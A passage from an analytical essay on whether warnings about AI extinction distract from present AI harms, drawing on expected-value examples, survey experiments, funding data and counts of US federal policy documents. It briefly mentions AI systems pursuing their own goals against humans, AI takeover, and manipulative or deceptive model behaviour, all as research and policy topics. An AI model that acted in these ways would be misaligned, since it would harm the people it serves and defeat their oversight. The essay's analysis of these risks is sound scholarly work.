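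Against the second premise, they argue that attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another, and that new investment could pay for work on both. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove biased material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this does nothing to reduce extinction risk.

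One of their objections now looks weaker. In the January 2025 preprint, they found little evidence that companies consistently steered discussion toward future risks. By September 2026, as Lennard reports, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were all publicly urging a slowdown because of existential risk. That still doesn't show that their warnings reduced anyone's concern about present harms. Risto Uuk, the preprint's second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. On the other side, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a co-author of the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google.

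The reconstructed argument concludes only that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, so it does not commit the fallacy of relative privation. To conclude that people should stop warning about extinction, a critic has to add that the distraction does more harm than the warnings do good. If extinction is a real possibility, some distraction may be acceptable. So the critic also has to claim that extinction is unlikely, which Swoboda and colleagues leave out of their reconstruction.

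### Less likely is not less bad

A town engineer who thinks a bridge is very unlikely to fall might tell an inspector to look at the potholes instead. The engineer can give this advice and still accept that a collapse would be worse than potholes. Richards and colleagues reason the same way about AI, and this is not a fallacy. Whether they are right depends on how unlikely extinction is.

Suppose a present harm kills 10,000 people a year for ten years, or 100,000 in all. Extinction would kill about 8 billion. The two are equal in expected deaths (deaths multiplied by their probability) when the chance of extinction over those ten years is 100,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 80,000.

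| Chance of extinction within ten years | Expected deaths | Compared with the present harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | about one-twelfth |
| 1 in 80,000 | 100,000 | equal |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 800 times |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 8,000 times |

If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the present harm is larger, but the expected harm from extinction is far larger at 1% and larger still at Hubinger's 10%. Calling extinction "extremely unlikely" doesn't settle which harm is larger, because many people would describe a chance of one in a thousand that way, and it would still mean 8 million expected deaths, 80 times as many as the present harm.

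The example leaves out future generations, which favors the present harm. It also counts only deaths, which favors the existential risk, since a wrongful arrest or a deepfake can ruin a life without ending it.

It also leaves out how solvable each problem is. Suppose one program would prevent a tenth of the present harm, saving 10,000 lives. If the chance of extinction is 1%, a second program at the same price would have to reduce that chance by only one part in 8,000 to save as many people in expectation. Nobody could measure so small a change, so the second program's supporters would have to argue for it in some other way. If the chance is one in a million, the first program is better even if the second would remove the risk entirely, because that would save only 8,000 people in expectation.

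### How low a probability can people ignore?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) responded to *Nature* with a principle from risk management, that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had been aiming for a disaster risk of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

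Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. A rate per flight doesn't translate neatly into a risk per decade, but taken at face value, the aviation figure is 125 times lower than the break-even point in the example above. If the real chance of extinction lay between the two, Price would still want people to take it seriously, even though the present harm would kill more people in expectation and could still deserve priority.

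Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on those who want to set the risk aside. Gebru puts it on those who assert the risk. When journalists ask her how she knows that "magical machine gods" don't exist, she replies that she is the wrong person to ask. Price compares the situation to an emergency room, where doctors accept many false alarms in order to miss as few heart attacks as possible. The comparison works as long as false alarms do little harm. A false alarm in a hospital leads to a few extra tests, and an unnecessary research program on extinction risk might waste relatively little. Halting AI development or placing it under nuclear-style controls would mean giving up a great deal, so either step needs better evidence than research does.

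Critics also object that tiny, poorly grounded probabilities should not determine decisions. Richards and colleagues compare the argument for prioritizing extinction to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because those who wrongly disbelieve face eternal damnation. If a possible loss is infinite, any chance of it above zero outweighs everything else. A finite but enormous loss creates the same problem, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging" because anyone could demand anything by threatening a large enough disaster.

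Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. He answers the complaint that they are poorly grounded by saying that risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. The first reply depends on the second, because if Hubinger's 10% is a guess, its size won't reassure someone who suspects that the true figure is one in a billion. But a sceptic's "extremely unlikely" is also a judgment, and in the example above, present harms come first only if the true chance is below 1 in 80,000, or about a thousandth of a percent.

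In 2023, Richards and colleagues gave another reason to doubt that experts really believed in the danger. They argued that AI researchers who believed in it would want to stop all AI research or have governments control it like nuclear weapons, and most did not. That was never strong evidence, since people often carry on with work they consider dangerous. It is weaker now that the heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown.

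### Critics who rank without dismissing

Some people who make the distraction argument explicitly accept that extinction risk deserves some attention. Mollick told Axios that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse" before complaining about the attention it gets. Richards and colleagues write that they don't want research on existential risk to stop, and that some of it, such as detecting manipulative behavior in AI systems, would bring immediate benefits. They object to making extinction by AI a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, on which governments spend relatively little because the probability is low. Mollick and Richards and colleagues are ranking concerns, as Hinton did in his remark about Gebru, and someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% can dispute their rankings without accusing anyone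 of a fallacy.

Hanna and Bender come closer to dismissing the risk of extinction, because they urge regulators not to fall for talk of it at all. But they do so because they think the danger is imaginary, not because they think discrimination or wage theft is worse, so if they are wrong, they are wrong about AI rather than guilty of the fallacy of relative privation.

In an exchange that Gebru recalls from 2015, she and Musk talked past each other. She asked him why he was so worried about AI, and whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. By her account, he answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. His answer compares how bad the two might be but leaves out how likely they are. If climate change were more than ten times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as AI was to kill everyone, it would be the larger threat in expected deaths.

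## Whether the two concerns compete

Both accusations depend on the trade-off premise, that any attention or money one problem gains is lost to the other. This may be true of some resources and not others. A newspaper reader can start worrying about a second danger and still worry about the first, but money a foundation spends on one problem is no longer available for the other.

### What people worry about

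In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the two concerns compete in individual opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks from AI. Others read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

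Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second and third studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, participants who had just read about extinction should have rated those harms lower.

The headlines did make extinction more vivid. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were less consistent:

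| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, and the adjustment accounts for the researchers' many comparisons. Only one effect, a rise in concern, has a P value clearly below the usual threshold of 0.05. The only fall, in the perceived impact of immediate harms, has a P value just above it.

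That fall is the experiments' best evidence for distraction, but it did not recur in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants to Study 2's 3,000. The studies also differed in that half of Study 2's participants were British, while Study 3's were all American and rated more statements. Based on its unadjusted P value of 0.45, the Study 3 estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large drop in concern therefore looks unlikely, at least among Americans, but a small one remains possible.

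In Study 3, participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. This is strange if they took "existential" to mean the death of everyone. A ten-point scale cannot capture the difference between a lost job and eight billion deaths, so the scores may be a poor measure of how people compare the two kinds of risk.

The larger limitation is that participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas an editor has to choose which one to put on the front page. Participants also saw the headlines only once, and years of alarming coverage could affect them differently. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

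The main finding is also evidence only that fear of extinction by AI does not reduce concern about bias, and it does not show whether concern about bias reduces fear of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction by AI, has complained that small current issues derailed the effort to prevent it.

### When people have to choose

A survey by campaigners made respondents choose between messages about AI, which the rating scales did not. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

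Jobs ranked first on average and children also scored well, while existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the lowest or second-lowest theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. If talk of extinction had distracted the public from present harms by October 2025, existential risk should have ranked higher.

The ranking depends partly on how the messages were worded. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's ranking, and other messages about extinction might have done better. The survey also measured what persuades people to act, but an unpersuasive message can still take up space in the news.

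Trippenbach and colleagues want rules against catastrophic risk, but they conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, because public demand for regulation on those subjects would create the conditions for rules on catastrophic risk too. They note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In that case, a present harm seems to have drawn attention to regulation in general. People who work on present harms might still distrust the strategy, since a campaign could use workers' fears to win rules against an AI takeover without winning anything for the workers.

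### Shares and amounts

Part of the disagreement about attention comes from measuring it in two ways, as a share of coverage and as a number of stories. Suppose a newspaper runs 10 stories about AI a month, 8 of them on present harms. After a wave of warnings about extinction, it runs 25 a month, 10 of them on present harms. The share on present harms has halved, from 80% to 40%, but the number has risen by two. A critic who says extinction has come to dominate the coverage and a defender who says present harms have lost none can therefore both be right.

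Google searches from 2022 and 2023 fit the defender's half of that example. After AI extinction risk made the news in spring 2023, searches for "AI ethics" rose by about one standard deviation (a measure of how much searches usually vary) compared with the months just after ChatGPT's launch. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation, though searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by the same amount. Prominent critics such as Whittaker and Bender also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Swoboda and colleagues likewise find that attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown.

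But ChatGPT had made people curious about AI in general, and searches for bias might have risen even faster without the warnings. Allowing for that general interest, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organization. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. This calculation assumes that no outside event affected both kinds of search at once, which is hard to believe, since a Senate hearing could easily do so.

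Grants are better evidence than curiosity on whether the two concerns compete, because money is scarcer. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and, after the first wave of warnings, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Ford's support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms and related problems.

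These figures show that funding for the people who complained of diversion did not collapse immediately. They can't show what the foundations would have given otherwise, and some of the grants may have been decided before the warnings, since a grant can take many months to arrange. A donor who cares about civil rights may also never have considered funding research on AI takeover, in which case the two causes were not competing for the same money.

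### Who sets the agenda

The claim that one concern distracts from the other is more plausible where total attention is fixed. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that international AI policy has a "visibility gap" between documented harms and speculative ones. They reviewed 167 papers on the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination and privacy violations to the exploitation of workers and damage to the environment. They write that Britain's 2023 AI safety summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, a joint effort by rich democracies to agree on principles for AI, instead gave priority to speculative global catastrophes.

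Their review shows that researchers had documented many harms, but it does not measure how much time governments spent on each. The summit's programme gives the charge some support. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. A summit has a fixed number of hours, so a smaller share of the programme does mean less time.

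The organizers said in advance that they did not mean to minimize bias or misinformation, which they thought national governments and existing international bodies could handle better. This division of labour is reasonable, but it works only if someone else takes up the problems the organizers leave out.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that same week, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so its protections on all these issues were temporary.

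Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, once made the distraction argument. Responding to Hoes and Gilardi's study in 2025, Narayanan admitted to having been "wrong about the distraction argument" and to having dropped it more than a year earlier. Narayanan distinguished distraction in individual opinion from distraction among the coalitions that lobby governments, and thought events had confirmed neither. In Narayanan's view, the ethics and safety camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is an informed observer's judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from someone who had argued the opposite.

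### What federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 US federal documents on AI, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance, whose last major activity was between January 2020 and January 2026. It counted how many mentioned each of 24 risks and how many of those set out detailed measures against it. The table shows nine of the risks.

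| Risk | Documents mentioning it | With detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
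| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and declining job quality | 36 | 7 |

Fewer than 6% of the documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, less than half as many as mention discrimination. If fear of an AI takeover had captured federal policy, this should be one of the most frequently mentioned risks. More documents mention dangerous capabilities, but that category includes abilities that criminals could misuse without any AI escaping control.

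Inequality and environmental harm get as little coverage as AI takeover does. Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more attention when they fit an established category of regulation, as privacy and computer security do. If so, displaced workers and people worried about takeover share a problem, which is that no existing agency is responsible for their concerns.

The counts are limited evidence about whether the two concerns compete. A bill that never passed counts as much as a law, and the collection usually leaves out general statutes, such as civil rights law, that also apply to AI. A language model scored the documents, after the researchers compared several models with human reviewers on six documents. Totals covering six years also can't show whether a rise in one subject caused a fall in another.

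### Work that serves both

Some measures help with both problems. Outside testing before release can uncover bias or deception in a model. Companies that must report serious incidents and pay for the damage they cause have a reason to avoid small failures as well as large ones. Both camps also need officials who understand AI and have the power to demand information from the companies that build it.

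Such overlap means the same effort can do more good. In the earlier model, which had no overlap, the best split of 100 units of effort gave 10 to problem A and 90 to problem B, and did 31.6 units of good. Suppose instead that 20 units go to work that counts fully toward both problems and the other 80 go to B. Problem A then gets the benefit of 20 units instead of 10, B gets the benefit of 100 instead of 90, and the good done rises to about 34.5.

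Not all work is like this, as the examples of biased training data and openly released models showed. A fund with a fixed budget for reducing harm still has to choose between removing biased data and studying how to keep control of powerful systems.

Causes can also damage each other's reputations even when they don't draw on the same funds. When campaigners list several dangers, opponents may respond only to the weakest. Some people who worry about extinction complain that the ethics camp's politics have made the word "safety" unwelcome in the Trump administration and in much of Congress. This complaint is the distraction argument in reverse, and it is also based mostly on impressions.

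People who want to halt the development of more powerful AI sometimes argue that a halt would serve everyone, since it would also slow job losses and give societies time to adapt. A halt would help with harms that depend on new systems, but it would not have helped Porcha Woodruff, because the police already had the software that misidentified her.

### If present harms add up

All these comparisons treat present harms and existential risk as separate problems. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that separating them is a mistake, and cites Hinton's remark about Gebru as an example. The usual picture is a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

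*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes ways existing AI could affect the risk of catastrophe from other known sources, and notes that AI could also help reduce that risk.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a story set in 2040 that doesn't depend on a machine seeking power. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have worn away public trust. Badly secured household devices give attackers a way into critical systems, surveillance has silenced dissent, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Unstable markets crash, people who no longer believe official information resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

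One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but the world recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring and simulations, but that leaves open how likely the scenario is.

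If the accumulative view is right, reducing a present harm is valuable partly because it helps prevent a later catastrophe. The program in the earlier example saves 10,000 lives by preventing a tenth of a present harm. If it also lowered by one in a million the chance of a collapse that would kill everyone, it would save another 8,000 lives in expectation, nearly doubling its value. A person who cared only about extinction would then have a reason to fund it.

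But the one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and critics who compare the case for prioritizing extinction to Pascal's wager would be inconsistent if they relied on such guesses to favour present harms. They could still argue that the accumulative path is better grounded because its first steps are already happening, but the remaining steps to permanent collapse are as unprecedented as an AI takeover.

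The two concerns still compete under the accumulative view. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, and a network of bodies monitoring different sectors to detect an accumulative one. The two systems could share information and some research methods, but they would need separate staff and budgets.

The view would also change which present harms come first. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. A government guided by the theory would put weak power grids and unstable markets ahead of most individual injustices. Woodruff's arrest would add to the larger danger mainly as one of many cases that together destroyed trust in the police and courts.
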